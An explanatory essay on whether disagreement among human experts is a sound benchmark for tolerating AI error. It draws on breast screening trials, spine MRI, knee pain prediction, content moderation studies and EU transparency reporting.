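Agreement was lower for first screens because the readers had no earlier mammograms for comparison. It was lower for women with cancer because the signs can be subtle, whereas most women without cancer are easy to clear. Agreement was lowest when both readers had high recall rates. Most of the extra women these readers recall don't have cancer, and each reader seems to pick different ones.

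The agreement figure for women with cancer includes cases in which neither reader chose to recall the woman. Of the 6,856 women with cancer, both readers chose to recall 3,251 and neither chose to recall 2,925, so nearly half of the agreement was on not recalling a woman who had cancer or would soon be diagnosed with it. Most of those cancers probably weren't visible yet, since many were found only at the next screen. Still, an AI that cleared all 2,925 women would agree with both readers in every case.

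Some of the disagreements may have been useful warnings. At least one reader wanted to recall 3,931 of the women with cancer, but the programme found only 3,539 cancers at that screen. So at least one reader had wanted to recall at least 392 of the women whose cancer was found later. Either arbitration overruled the recall or further tests found no cancer. Some of these women may have developed a new cancer afterwards, but some of the readers were probably right to want a recall.

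Quinn and colleagues recommend that future studies benchmark AI against the established variability between readers. That would at least show what an AI is replacing. But if the benchmark were percentage agreement, an AI that never recalled anyone, and so missed every cancer, would score almost as well as a human reader. On later screens it would agree with each reader about 96% of the time, while the two readers agree with each other 97% of the time.

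### Kappa when recalls are rare

Kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, was the same for first and later screens even though the readers agreed less on first screens. The reason is that kappa depends heavily on how common recalls are. Suppose two readers examine 1,000 mammograms and disagree about 40 of them, first in a screening programme where each recalls 4% of the women and then in a clinic where each recalls half:

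| | Each recalls 4% | Each recalls 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Both recall | 20 | 480 |
| Only reader A recalls | 20 | 20 |
| Only reader B recalls | 20 | 20 |
| Neither recalls | 940 | 480 |
| Agreement | 96% | 96% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 92.3% | 50% |
| Kappa | 0.48 | 0.92 |

At a 4% recall rate, two readers would agree on 92.3% of cases by chance alone, because both clear almost everyone. Their skill adds 3.7 of the remaining 7.7 percentage points. At a 50% recall rate, it adds 46 of the remaining 50.

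This can make an AI look far more consistent than people. If a developer tests an AI on a collection in which half the women have cancer and gets a kappa of 0.92 against a radiologist, it is misleading to compare that with the 0.48 that two radiologists get in ordinary screening. In the English data, readers agreed less often about women with cancer than about women without it. Yet kappa was higher for the women with cancer, at around 0.80 compared with 0.59 or less, because readers chose to recall about half of them.

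Quinn and colleagues conclude that kappa is unsuitable for screening and prefer measures that depend less on the recall rate. One of these, the prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK), is twice the agreement rate minus 1, so it is 0.92 in both columns.

That removes one problem but brings back another, because an AI that never recalls anyone would have a PABAK of about 0.93 on the later English screens, close to the readers' 0.94, even though its kappa with any reader is exactly 0. The low kappa in the first column is also justified, because the readers agreed on only 20 of the 60 women whom either of them wanted to recall, compared with 480 of 520 in the second column. An evaluator who has the four counts, ideally separately for women with and without cancer, can see all of this without choosing a coefficient.

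### One patient at ten MRI centres

Radiologists who write a full report can disagree about much more than the English readers, who had only one decision to make about each woman. In *Variability in diagnostic error rates of 10 MRI centers* (2017), a 63-year-old woman with back pain and symptoms in her right leg had MRIs of her lower spine at ten centres within three weeks. The ten reports contained 49 distinct findings. None appeared in all ten reports, only one appeared in nine, and about a third appeared in just one report. Kappa across all the findings was 0.20.

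Two of the researchers, both spine specialists, read further scans made just before and just after the ten and agreed on a list of 25 findings. On average, the centres missed 10.9 of these findings and reported 1.6 that weren't on the list.

An expert-disagreement test would be nearly useless here. If the centres' mistakes were independent and equally likely for every finding, the differences from a typical centre's report would be:

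| Report | Findings on which it differs from a typical centre's |
|---|---|
| Another centre's | 15.5 |
| All 25 findings and no false ones | 12.5 |
| A blank page | 15.7 |

Software that produced blank reports would differ from the centres barely more than the centres differ from each other. Real centres probably differed by somewhat less than 15.5, since some findings are easier to see than others, but a test that blank reports nearly pass can't protect anyone.

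The 44% miss rate is less certain than the disagreement among the reports. It depends on the judgment of a panel of two, who were testing their own hypothesis that reports vary a lot, and no surgery confirmed their findings. Some of the "misses" may be minor wear that a radiologist saw but didn't think was worth mentioning. The study also covers only one patient.

More recent evidence on spine MRI is similar but less dramatic. *Reliability of surgeon-reported MRI findings to a national spine register* checked the findings Norwegian surgeons had recorded and found that reliability was moderate for two types and weak or minimal for six.

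### Averaging the readers

Researchers often compare an AI with radiologists by averaging the radiologists' sensitivity and specificity separately. Oakden-Rayner and Palmer (2020), in *Docs are ROCs*, cite a review in which at least 70% of studies comparing AI with people used such simple averages. They argue that this method underestimates human performance.

Radiologists with the same skill can use different thresholds. One who recalls women more readily catches more cancers but raises more false alarms. Plotting sensitivity against the false alarm rate for every possible threshold gives a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which bulges towards the corner where a perfect reader would be. The results of two equally skilled readers are two points on the same curve, and their average is on the straight line between them, inside the curve.

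Suppose readers A and B can tell women with cancer from healthy women equally well. Each forms a degree of suspicion about every woman, and the two groups' suspicion levels follow bell curves whose centres are two standard deviations apart. A recalls only obvious cases, and B recalls anyone slightly suspicious:

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Reader A | 50% | 98% |
| Reader B | 98% | 50% |
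| Average of A and B | 74% | 74% |
| Either reader, using a threshold halfway between | 84% | 84% |
| AI | 80% | 80% |

The AI beats the readers' average by six points on both measures, but it is less skilled than either reader. If its suspicion scores also follow two bell curves, raising its threshold until its specificity matched A's would leave it catching 38% of cancers, compared with 50% for A.

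Oakden-Rayner and Palmer recommend fitting one summary curve through all the readers, a standard method for combining studies of medical tests. They compared the area under this curve with the area under the AI's curve. An area of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. In a well-known study of skin cancer, the AI had appeared to beat the average dermatologist, but its area was 0.94 and the dermatologists' was 0.97. The developers of CheXNet, an AI that detects pneumonia on chest X-rays, had reported that its F1 score was significantly better than the radiologists' average. Its area was 0.77, against 0.73 for the radiologists, but with only four radiologists and about 60 cases of pneumonia, the interval for the radiologists' area ran from 0.66 to 0.83.

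Most of these reanalyses rely on points that Oakden-Rayner and Palmer read off published graphs by eye, so small differences in area don't mean much. A summary curve also includes thresholds that few of the readers may ever use.

The simple average correctly describes the care patients get now, inconsistent thresholds included. A patient with cancer who is assigned to A or B at random has a 74% chance that the reader will catch it, and she would be better off with the AI. But the average is a poor guide to what radiologists can do, because a hospital could reach 84% on both measures by getting A and B to agree on a threshold.

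### MASAI: counting the cancers that came later

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial randomly assigned about 106,000 Swedish women to ordinary screening, with two radiologists per mammogram, or to screening with AI. This allowed it to compare the two kinds of screening without asking whether the AI agreed with radiologists. In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score and marked suspicious areas. Two radiologists read each mammogram with the highest score, and one radiologist read each of the others.

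The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, because those are the cancers that screening failed to catch in time. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The ratio was 0.88, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the result is compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The upper end is just within the 20% non-inferiority margin that the trial had set in advance. This shows that AI-supported screening is not much worse by this measure, but not that it is better.

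Sensitivity improved significantly, from 73.8% to 80.5%, while specificity was 98.5% in both groups. The improvement needs careful interpretation because the trial could count only the cancers that someone found. According to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it. With about 53,000 women in each group, that is roughly 74 more cancers found at screening, but the AI group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers.

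Most of the extra cancers, then, would not have caused symptoms before the next screen. Some would have become dangerous later, and finding those early is the purpose of screening. Others might never have harmed the woman, in which case finding them led to unnecessary treatment. Detecting either kind raises sensitivity. The European panel considers a real benefit more likely, since most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. The next round of screening should help settle the question, because if AI found those cancers early, ordinary screening should start to catch up.

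The AI-supported readings found 74 extra cancers and would probably have passed an expert-disagreement test, but a system that found 74 fewer would have passed just as easily. Either change amounts to 0.14% of the women in the group, which is too small to notice among ordinary disagreements. Pairs of English readers disagreed about 2.8% of women at later screens and 6.4% at first screens.

The stronger evidence, on interval cancers, appeared in January 2026, about three years after the last women joined MASAI in December 2022. An interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, which *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises, had found a higher detection rate with AI, but the difference wasn't quite significant (p = 0.052). The software, Transpara, changed in the meantime. MASAI used version 1.7, and the Norwegian comparison seems to have tested that same version against version 2.1. It found that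 the two versions gave their top score to about the same share of interval cancers, which is some reason to think that MASAI's result still applies.

England has started a larger, £10 million trial of nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world’s largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that recruitment had begun by early December.

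The women in another Swedish trial, ScreenTrustMRI, had negative mammograms, but an AI put them at high risk, so the AI and the radiologists had, in a sense, disagreed. Some of the women then had an MRI, which detects breast cancer more reliably than a mammogram. Hall (2026), in *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI*, reports that "early detection failure" was less than a fifth as common among women who had the MRI as among those who did not.

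A test against the radiologists' readings would have counted all the AI's flags as false alarms, but some of these women had cancers that an MRI could find. Much of the fivefold difference is due to the MRI itself, though. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*, an earlier report from the trial, cites a Dutch study in which having an MRI cut interval cancers by more than 80%. The fivefold figure compares women with and without an MRI, so it doesn't show how much better the AI was at selecting women than another method would have been.

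### Training on pain instead of grades

Radiologists grade knee arthritis on X-rays from 0 to 4, using a scale that doctors developed decades ago in white British populations. The grade is often a poor guide to how much the knee hurts. Black patients in the United States report more pain than white patients with the same grade, and many researchers had concluded that the extra pain came from something outside the knee, such as stress.

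In 2021 a group of computer scientists, economists and health researchers tested this by training a network to predict each patient's own pain score from the X-ray, rather than the radiologists' grade. They used 25,049 images from 2,877 people for training and tested the network on 1,295 others. On a 100-point scale, Black patients' scores were 10.6 points worse than other patients'. Adjusting for the radiologists' grade reduced the gap by 9%, to 9.7 points, while adjusting for the network's prediction reduced it by 43%, to 6.1. Much of the pain that the grade doesn't explain therefore seems to be related to something visible in the knee.

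Two results count against the possibility that the network worked out patients' race from the X-ray and then predicted more pain for Black patients. The possibility is serious, since a 2021 paper co-written by Oakden-Rayner reported that AI can recognise a patient's race in medical images. The network predicted pain better than the grade did within each racial group. And when the researchers trained it without any Black patients, so that it could not learn that they report more pain, it still explained 2.3 times as much of the gap as the grade did. With a diverse training set of the same size, the figure was 4.9 times.

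An expert-disagreement test would have compared the network with the radiologists' grades, and the network might well have failed. The grade and the other features that radiologists commonly record explained only 73% of the variation in the network's scores. The test would count the remaining 27% as error, although any new information about pain has to be there. Adding more radiologists would not have helped, because they would all have used the same scale. A developer who wanted to pass the test would have trained the network on the grades and never found the discrepancy.

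That is also the easier way to build such a system. According to National Academies slides about the study, X-rays with a radiologist's interpretation are easy to find, but those paired with patients' reports of pain are much harder to get.

Pain is also an imperfect standard. *An Algorithmic Approach to Understanding Osteoarthritic Knee Pain* (Hill, Byrum and colleagues, 2023) used more than 50,000 X-rays from the same long-running project and notes that factors outside the knee also affect how patients perceive pain. The 2021 network explained only 16% of the variation in pain between knees, compared with 10% for the grade. That is too little to tell one patient how much their knee should hurt, but enough to study differences between groups. The researchers couldn't say which features of the knee the network used.

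Patients with higher grades are more likely to be offered a knee replacement, so changing how knees are scored could affect who gets surgery. If the network's score replaced the grade, the share of Black patients' knees that might qualify would rise from 11% to 22%. The study could not test whether surgery would relieve the pain in those additional knees.

*Racial disparities in pain and total knee arthroplasty across knee osteoarthritis phenotypes* (Alkhatatbeh, Alkhatatbeh and colleagues, 2026) found a similar mismatch in a separate set of US patients. The researchers sorted 20,030 people with knee arthritis into three groups by age, X-ray grade, pain and other illnesses. One group had much more pain than their grades would predict, with a typical score of 8 out of 10. Black patients made up 54% of that group and about 30% of each of the other two. People in that group were also less likely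 to later have a knee replacement than those in the group with the most visible damage, even after adjusting for grade and pain. But the grades came from an AI trained to reproduce the standard scale, and the researchers didn't look for other signs in the images. The study confirms that the standard grade leaves a lot of pain unexplained, but it doesn't show whether the cause is in the knee.

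## Content moderation: disagreement about rules and values

Whether a post is hateful depends on the platform's rules, how people read the post and what they consider harmful, whereas the amount of carbohydrate in a meal or the presence of cancer in a breast does not depend on anyone's opinion. An evaluator therefore needs to know why moderators disagree before using their disagreement to decide how much AI error to tolerate.

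### Slips, unclear rules and different values

A slip is a verdict that the moderator would take back on a second look. Software makes slips too. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from a Reddit moderation log in which a word filter for transgender topics removed a comment containing "entrenched" because the filter matched the letters "tren".

Researchers can measure people's slips by showing them the same item twice. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, had people rate 1.8 million online comments for toxicity, and some of them rated the same comment more than once. Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) calculated in *The Disagreement Deconvolution* that people contradicted their own earlier answer 29% of the time on comments that about 60% of the annotators called toxic.

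Unclear rules cause disagreement even among careful moderators. Bluesky, a social network similar to Twitter, defines a rude post as one that is impolite "without constructive purpose". Two people can agree that a joke about a politician is impolite but disagree about whether it has a constructive purpose. The platform can fix this by making the rule more precise, as Ng recommended for scratches on phones, but people applying a precise rule can agree on a poor classification. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) retells the story of a research team that worked hard to get its coders to agree about violence on television. They did agree, but they put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as an action crime series.

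Some disagreement remains even when people are attentive and understand the rule in the same way. Gordon and colleagues cite one study in which a definition of hate speech did little to improve annotators' agreement, and another in which feminist and antiracist activists labelled posts differently from each other. Kraus and Kroll call this kind of disagreement signal rather than noise, and want researchers to preserve it. They expect almost none when people count the words in a document, but a lot when people identify sexist or political language, because those judgments draw on people's own beliefs and experience.

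In content moderation, expert disagreement gives much support for tolerating AI error only when it comes from differences in values. If two reasonable moderators would reach opposite verdicts on a post because their values differ, it is hard to blame an AI for siding with one of them. When moderators disagree because one of them slipped, counting that disagreement just loosens the standard for the AI. If they disagree because a rule is unclear, the platform should clarify the rule before testing moderators or an AI on it.

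### Who decides what the correct verdict is?

The writer of one post in a hate speech dataset complains that "these people" have lost touch with reality and are destroying everything "we built". In *Knowing When to Escalate*, Wawer and Chudziak (2026) report that human annotators disagreed strongly about the post, with a disagreement score of 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1. There are at least four ways to decide the correct verdict.

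The people who wrote the rule could decide whether the post breaks it. Bluesky's rule on intolerance covers discrimination against protected groups, so its policy team would want to know who "these people" are. The post may break the rule if they are migrants, but probably doesn't if they are a party's voters. The team's ruling is the natural standard for judging whether an AI applies the rules it was given. But if the team rewrites the rule, the AI's error rate will change even though the AI and the post have not. A ruling also can't show that the rule is good.

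An appeal could decide whether the post is hateful. Users in the EU can contest a decision within the platform and then take it to an independent body. One such body, Appeals Centre Europe, accepts disputes about posts that platforms left up as well as posts they removed, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that platforms overturned about 30% of the 165 million decisions that users contested internally over two years. *EU moderation watchdog says social media giants hate taking down hate speech* (Page, 2026) reports that the Appeals Centre overturned 70% of platforms' decisions to leave reported hate speech up. The post could therefore be judged acceptable in the internal appeal and hateful in the external one. Most posts never reach either stage. People mainly contest decisions they think are wrong, so appeals, like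 biopsies in breast screening, check an unrepresentative selection of cases.

A majority vote could decide whether a post should be removed. But if 60% of users would remove it, a panel of three users chosen at random would still vote to keep it 35% of the time, and an AI that removed it would be marked wrong. A larger panel would give a more consistent answer, though even a large majority can misjudge a harm it never experiences.

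The people the post is about could decide, since they probably know best how such posts affect them. If "these people" are migrants, the platform could ask migrants, but they would not all agree, and someone would have to choose which ones to ask. A party's voters might use the same right to get criticism of themselves removed. The choice of group can also change which AI passes, as it did with the Latinx annotators in the AltRA-Test study.

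*Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) distinguishes two roles for a panel. It can stand in for a correct label that exists independently of the panel, or its preferences can themselves be the standard. If the policy team's ruling defines the correct label, moderators' votes are only evidence of that label, and all of them can be wrong. A poll of all users, however, can't be wrong if the majority's view defines the correct label. The ground-truth baseline can therefore work for content moderation, but only after someone has chosen whose verdict counts.

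### Disputes between Reddit's moderators

Alipour and colleagues analysed 4.3 million approvals and removals from 24 subreddits over the five years to November 2022. They counted a case as disputed if different moderators took opposite actions on it. Disputed cases accounted for 13.5% of all actions. Trolling made up almost 10% of the disputed cases for which moderators gave reasons and 5% of the undisputed ones. Moderators seldom disputed removals for formatting, where the rules are simple.

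This probably understates how much moderators disagree. They took only about 1.15 actions per comment, so "undisputed" often means that only one moderator acted. Gordon and colleagues cite a study in which two moderators from a popular subreddit labelled the same comments with a kappa of only 0.46.

However, many of the recorded disputes were between a person and a bot. The paper's figures for this are hard to reconcile, since 54% of the disputed material involved only humans, yet 87% of the disputed sequences began with a bot and ended with a person. When a bot acted first, it removed the content 95% of the time and people usually restored it, which looks more like correcting mistakes than disagreeing about values.

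When one person reversed another's decision, the person reversing it had been a moderator 51 days longer on average. The researchers interpret this as experts correcting novices. But 51 days is a modest gap, and senior moderators may just have more authority to make the final decision.

The researchers also asked six language models to approve or remove comments, given the subreddit's description and rules. They counted the last action in the log as correct. These are the results for Llama 70B, the best of the six, on macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for approvals and removals:

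| Type of case | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Undisputed, only humans involved | 0.61 |
| Disputed, bot involved | 0.59 |
| Disputed, only humans involved | 0.51 |
| Undisputed, bot involved | 0.51 |

Random guessing would score about 0.5, so the model was almost no help on disputes between people. Alipour and colleagues suspect that better models may not help much either, because the text is ambiguous. They may be right, but the test is weak evidence for this because the models saw each comment without the conversation around it. Even on undisputed human decisions, the best model reached only 0.61. The subreddits were also mostly political or controversial ones that had chosen to publish their logs.

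The choice of baseline matters most in disputed cases. If the last action is treated as correct, a model that agrees with the overruled moderator makes an error, but under the expert-disagreement baseline it doesn't, because a human moderator made the same decision. However, every disputed case includes at least one approval and one removal, so either decision matches some moderator's, and random guessing would score as well as a careful model on these cases.

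### Rudeness on Bluesky

*Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* (Chou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models on 520 posts that Bluesky's moderation service had labelled rude and 786 random posts without a label. Two authors labelled the same posts, using Bluesky's definition. The models agreed with the moderation service on 84–91% of the posts, and the human raters agreed with each other on 83–92%.

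The overlap is decent evidence that the models interpret the rule much as these people do. If a model labeled as many posts rude as Bluesky did but chose them at random, it would agree with Bluesky only about 52% of the time. Replacing one human rater with a model would probably not have made the group noticeably less consistent.

But the human range comes from comparing just three pairs of raters, the moderation service with each of the two researchers and the researchers with each other. Two professional moderators might agree more or less often than these pairs did. The researchers believe that people rather than software made Bluesky's decisions, because most labels appeared at least a day after the post. That delay is suggestive but not conclusive. Filters at the company hosting three of the models also blocked the requests for about a tenth of the posts, and Chou and colleagues counted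 each blocked request as a "rude" verdict by the model.

The sample also differs greatly from what a moderator faces. Rude posts made up 40% of it, but the moderation service had labelled only 26 posts as rude among the 4.3 million English text posts that the researchers collected. The models flagged 4–9% of the posts that none of the three human raters considered rude. At 4%, a model would flag about 170,000 of the 4.3 million posts. Some would be rude posts that no moderator had seen, but most would probably be false alarms. An agreement rate measured on the balanced sample doesn't show this.

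### What a majority label hides

Ten annotators may vote 10 to 0 or 6 to 4 that a comment is toxic. The majority label is the same, so a model that answers "toxic" is scored as fully correct in both cases, even though four annotators disagree with it in the second.

Annotators disagree most often about the posts that a platform might remove. Gordon and colleagues describe a dataset of 24,000 tweets with a reported agreement of 92%. A majority of annotators called 5% of the tweets hate speech, but all of them did so for only 1.3%. About three-quarters of the tweets that a majority called hate speech therefore had at least one dissenter. Overall agreement was high because hardly anyone found most of the tweets hateful.

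The disagreement deconvolution is Gordon and colleagues' 2021 method for scoring a model against individual people instead of the majority. It tries to remove slips first, so that the model loses marks only for contradicting someone's settled opinion. For a yes-or-no question, it works like this:

1. Estimate how often people give an answer that isn't their usual one. If this happens with probability p, two answers from the same person differ with probability r = 2p(1 − p), which gives p = (1 − √(1 − 2r)) ÷ 2. For the comments on which people contradicted themselves 29% of the time, p is about 0.18.
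2. Correct the split, using adjusted share = (observed share − p) ÷ (1 − 2p). A 60–40 split becomes about 65–35, because slips had made opinion look more evenly divided than it was.
3. Draw about ten labels for each comment at random from the corrected split.
4. Score the model against all of these labels. If it calls this comment toxic, it is right about 65% of the time.

Gordon and colleagues applied this deconvolution to a model trained on the Jigsaw comments. The model's area under the ROC curve was 0.973 against majority labels, close to perfect, but fell to 0.726 after the deconvolution. The share of "toxic" labels that the model matched fell from 83% to 50%. Always giving the majority answer still scored 99.7% on the older task of deciding which meaning a word has in a sentence, because people rarely disagree about that.

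On the Jigsaw data, always giving the majority answer scored 0.734, and the real model scored almost as high. Because this measure scores how well a model ranks comments, a model that ranked them by the share of people who find them toxic could do better than one that only answers yes or no. So 0.734 isn't quite the maximum that Gordon and colleagues take it to be. Still, most of the apparent loss of accuracy came from people disagreeing with each other, which a better model can't fix.

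The correction for slips is only partial. Gordon and colleagues checked it on comments that the same people had rated at least three times, and it moved the measured accuracy about a quarter of the way towards the figure based on people's usual answers. It also can't separate disagreement caused by unclear rules from disagreement about values, because someone who misreads a rule the same way every time is as consistent as someone with a settled opinion.

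### How many raters each post needs

A small panel often misses a split in opinion. If 60% of people would remove a post, three raters will be unanimous 28% of the time, while ten will be unanimous less than 1% of the time.

Korn and Welty simulated thousands of ways of dividing a budget between items and raters to find designs that would reliably detect a difference between two models. They used real ratings of toxicity, offensiveness and chatbot safety. The usual one to five raters per item were often too few, and evaluators often needed more than ten. Adding items helped more than adding raters when checking a model against the majority vote, but adding raters helped more when capturing the range of opinion. With a good design, about 1,000 ratings in total could be enough, such as 50 posts with 20 raters each.

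This may explain why earlier studies gave opposite advice. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that, on a fixed budget, collecting as many as 100 ratings per item could give more reproducible results than collecting fewer. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rating documents once each gave more stable rankings than rating half as many twice each. That study had only three ratings per item, so it could not test large panels.

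A rater who is strict about one comment is likely to be strict about the next, so several labels from one rater give less independent information than the same number from different raters. When *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) simulated separate groups of raters, each working through its own batch, the best number of raters per toxicity comment rose from 9 to 20.

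### A distribution or a verdict?

Some researchers conclude that an AI should reproduce the distribution of human judgements. For a post that 60% of people would remove, the right output would be "60%" rather than "remove" or "keep". This preserves the minority's view, and it means the AI's output can be right or wrong even when there is no correct verdict on the post.

Gordon and colleagues object that a platform still has to act. YouTube must decide whether a video can carry advertising, and a comment site whether to remove a comment. Even a model that predicts the 60–40 split perfectly can't produce a verdict that more than 60% of people accept. Choosing verdicts at random in the same proportions would be worse, because a randomly chosen person would agree with the outcome only 52% of the time and identical posts would get different verdicts.

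A distribution is still useful, though the objection shows that it is not enough. A platform could remove only the posts that at least 80% of people would remove and put a warning on more divided ones, but it would need to know the split to do so. Some platforms also don't need one verdict for everyone. Bluesky lets users choose which moderation services to subscribe to, so the same post can carry a warning for one reader and none for another.

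### Sending contested posts to people

A 2026 proposal by Wawer and Chudziak would let AI handle the clear cases and pass some of the contested ones to people. Five copies of one language model judge each post. Their instructions emphasise different concerns: preventing harm, cultural context, community norms, free expression and the law. Each copy decides whether to keep or remove the post and explains why. A program then measures how similar the explanations are and sorts the posts into four groups:

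| Verdicts | Explanations | Posts out of 1,000 | Average human disagreement (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least four of five agree | Similar | 41 | 0.59 |
| At least four of five agree | Different | 197 | 0.34 |
| Split | Different | 635 | 0.73 |
| Split | Similar | 127 | 0.81 |

Wawer and Chudziak consider the last group the best candidates for human review. If the copies identify the same things in a post but reach opposite verdicts, the dispute may be about values. In the post about "these people", all the copies identified the degrading language and the political context. Those told to focus on harm and community norms chose to remove the post, and those told to focus on free expression and the law chose to keep it.

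The method predicted moderately well which posts fell in the quarter that people disagreed about most, with an F1 score of 0.59. Measuring only how much the explanations differed scored 0.51, and flagging every post would have scored 0.40. The advantage disappeared when all five copies had the same instructions.

Running a platform this way would currently be hard. The copies split on 762 of the 1,000 posts, so sending every split to a person would save little work. Sending only the 127 of those with similar explanations could catch at most about half of the 250 most disputed posts. People also disagreed quite a lot about the 41 posts on which the copies agreed for similar reasons, which are supposed to be the safest to automate.

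Wawer and Chudziak acknowledge that the method can't show why people disagree. The post about "these people" may have divided annotators only because they couldn't see whom it meant. The researchers also haven't tried the method with professional moderators. A single moderator adds just one more opinion on a contested post, so it seems better to send such posts to several moderators, or to more experienced ones, as Alipour and colleagues suggest.

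### Error rates under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish the accuracy and error rate of their automated moderation, according to the European Commission. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation “accuracy” in the Digital Services Act*, point out that the Act doesn't specify which ground truth or dataset to use. They add that literal accuracy is unsuitable when violations are rare, because a system that never removed anything would score well, as would a breast-screening AI that never recalled anyone.

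Even the error rate for removals can vary enormously with the reference standard. Suppose an automated system removes 100,000 posts. Users appeal against 5,000 of these removals and win 1,500 times. The platform's reviewers also recheck 1,000 of the removals, chosen at random, and disagree with 80. All these error rates describe the same system:

| What counts as an error | Error rate |
|---|---|
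| A successful appeal, as a share of all removals | 1.5% |
| A removal that the platform's reviewers would reverse | 8% |
| A successful appeal, as a share of all appeals | 30% |

None of them counts the rule-breaking posts that the system left up.

*Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content* (Thomas, Kelley and colleagues, 2024), a study by Google staff, treated the decisions of Google's trained policy raters as ground truth. Other researchers rechecked 500 of these decisions. They disagreed with at most 2% of the decisions that a comment broke a given policy, but with 8% of the decisions that a comment broke none. They couldn't judge another 15% of the supposedly harmless comments without seeing the conversation. If the researchers were right about the 8%, a perfect AI would flag those comments, and each flag would count as a false alarm. However, the researchers were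 not trained policy raters and had less context. The study also doesn't show which standard Google uses in its reports under the Act.

The European Commission's *Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* introduced common templates for the reports, including a part on automated moderation and indicators of accuracy. The first reports to use them cover the second half of 2025. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compared the reports of eight large platforms with the 630 million individual decisions those platforms had filed in a public EU database. All eight had problems with the format, timeliness, consistency or completeness of their data, and some gave information in their reports that conflicted with their database entries.

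Earlier research that Trujillo and colleagues cite found that X, Facebook and Instagram reported extensive use of fully automated moderation, but their database entries did not describe the decisions as fully automated. An error rate for automated decisions means little if it is unclear which decisions were automated. Outsiders also can't recalculate the error rate with a different reference standard, because the entries don't identify the posts.

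## Errors of equal size and different kind

An AI that errs as much as a radiologist may still be an unacceptable replacement if it fails on cases almost any radiologist would get right, repeats the same mistake in every hospital, or is usually excellent but occasionally wildly wrong. Anyone who relies on the expert-disagreement baseline overlooks these differences by assuming that equal amounts of error are equally tolerable.

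### Errors on easy cases

UK radiologists must pass an exam, the Fellowship of the Royal College of Radiologists (FRCR), before they can practise independently. One part used to give candidates 35 minutes to read 30 X-rays, with a pass mark of 90%. Shelmerdine, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Can artificial intelligence pass the Fellowship of the Royal College of Radiologists*, gave ten mock versions of this part to 26 radiologists who had recently passed the exam and to Smarturgences, commercial software for detecting fractures and chest problems. On the images it was built to read, the software was right 79.5% of the time, compared with 84.8% for the average radiologist.

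On 148 of the 300 radiographs, more than 90% of the 26 radiologists gave the correct reading. The software got 14 of these wrong, with ten false alarms and four misses. It missed two broken bones in the foot that every radiologist found, and it reported a fracture in a child's normal shoulder. On those 14 images the radiologists made 12 errors in 364 readings, or about 3%. If their error rate was similar on the other 134, the average radiologist misread about five of the 148.

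The software correctly read ten of the 20 images that most of the 26 radiologists misread, while the average radiologist correctly read just under six. It found a broken wrist bone that all 26 had missed. Both comparisons slightly exaggerate the differences, because the researchers sorted the images by how well these same radiologists had read them.

If the software improved until it made as many errors as the average radiologist, but still made them in these places, patients with subtle fractures would benefit and patients with obvious ones would be worse off. Neither the total number of errors nor a test based on expert disagreement would show this. Experts hardly ever disagree about obvious fractures, so most of the disagreement used to set the AI's error allowance comes from difficult images. When all the images are pooled, the AI can make those allowed errors on the easy ones.

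How much the kind of error matters depends partly on whether a radiologist checks the AI's work. A radiologist who looks at every image will catch an obvious mistake more easily than a subtle one. If nobody looks, a patient whose obvious fracture the AI missed goes without a diagnosis that any radiologist would have made.

In *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, Pauling, Laidlow-Singh and colleagues (2025) tested a newer version of the same software on 336 radiographs of children with brittle bones. At least five of the seven radiologists contradicted the software in 86 cases and were right in 76, including 26 in which all seven were right. The pattern from 2022 persisted, although the software had not been trained for this disease and the reference standard was only the verdict of two other radiologists.

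Exam results alone can't show what kinds of errors a model makes. *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), from a developer of radiology AI, found that no general-purpose model passed any of 70 mock papers in the old FRCR format. The number of papers passed doesn't show whether the models failed on subtle fractures or obvious ones.

### The same mistake twice

How much a second reading of a mammogram helps depends on whether the two readers miss the same cancers. If each reader misses a share p of cancers, and their misses have a correlation of ρ (rho), then:

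share missed by both = p² + ρp(1 − p)

The p² is what two independent readers would both miss. The rest is the extra overlap, which grows with the correlation. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a more general version for readers with different error rates. If each reader misses 10% of cancers, the results are:

| Pair of readers | Correlation of misses | Missed by both |
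|---|---|---|
| Independent readers | 0 | 1% |
| Readers whose misses partly overlap | 0.5 | 5.5% |
| The same AI used twice | 1 | 10% |

An AI that misses 10% of cancers could easily pass an interchangeability test against radiologists who also miss 10%, because the test replaces one reader at a time. A clinic that then uses the AI for both readings gets no benefit from the second.

Human readers are not independent either. In the English screening records that Quinn and colleagues analysed, each reader decided against recalling about 48% of the women with cancer, and both decided against it for 43%. If the readers were independent, the second figure would be 23%. The correlation between their decisions is about 0.8, though much of it is because many of the cancers were not yet visible. Radiologists also learn from the same textbooks and teachers, which may be why all 26 in the FRCR study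 missed the same wrist fracture.

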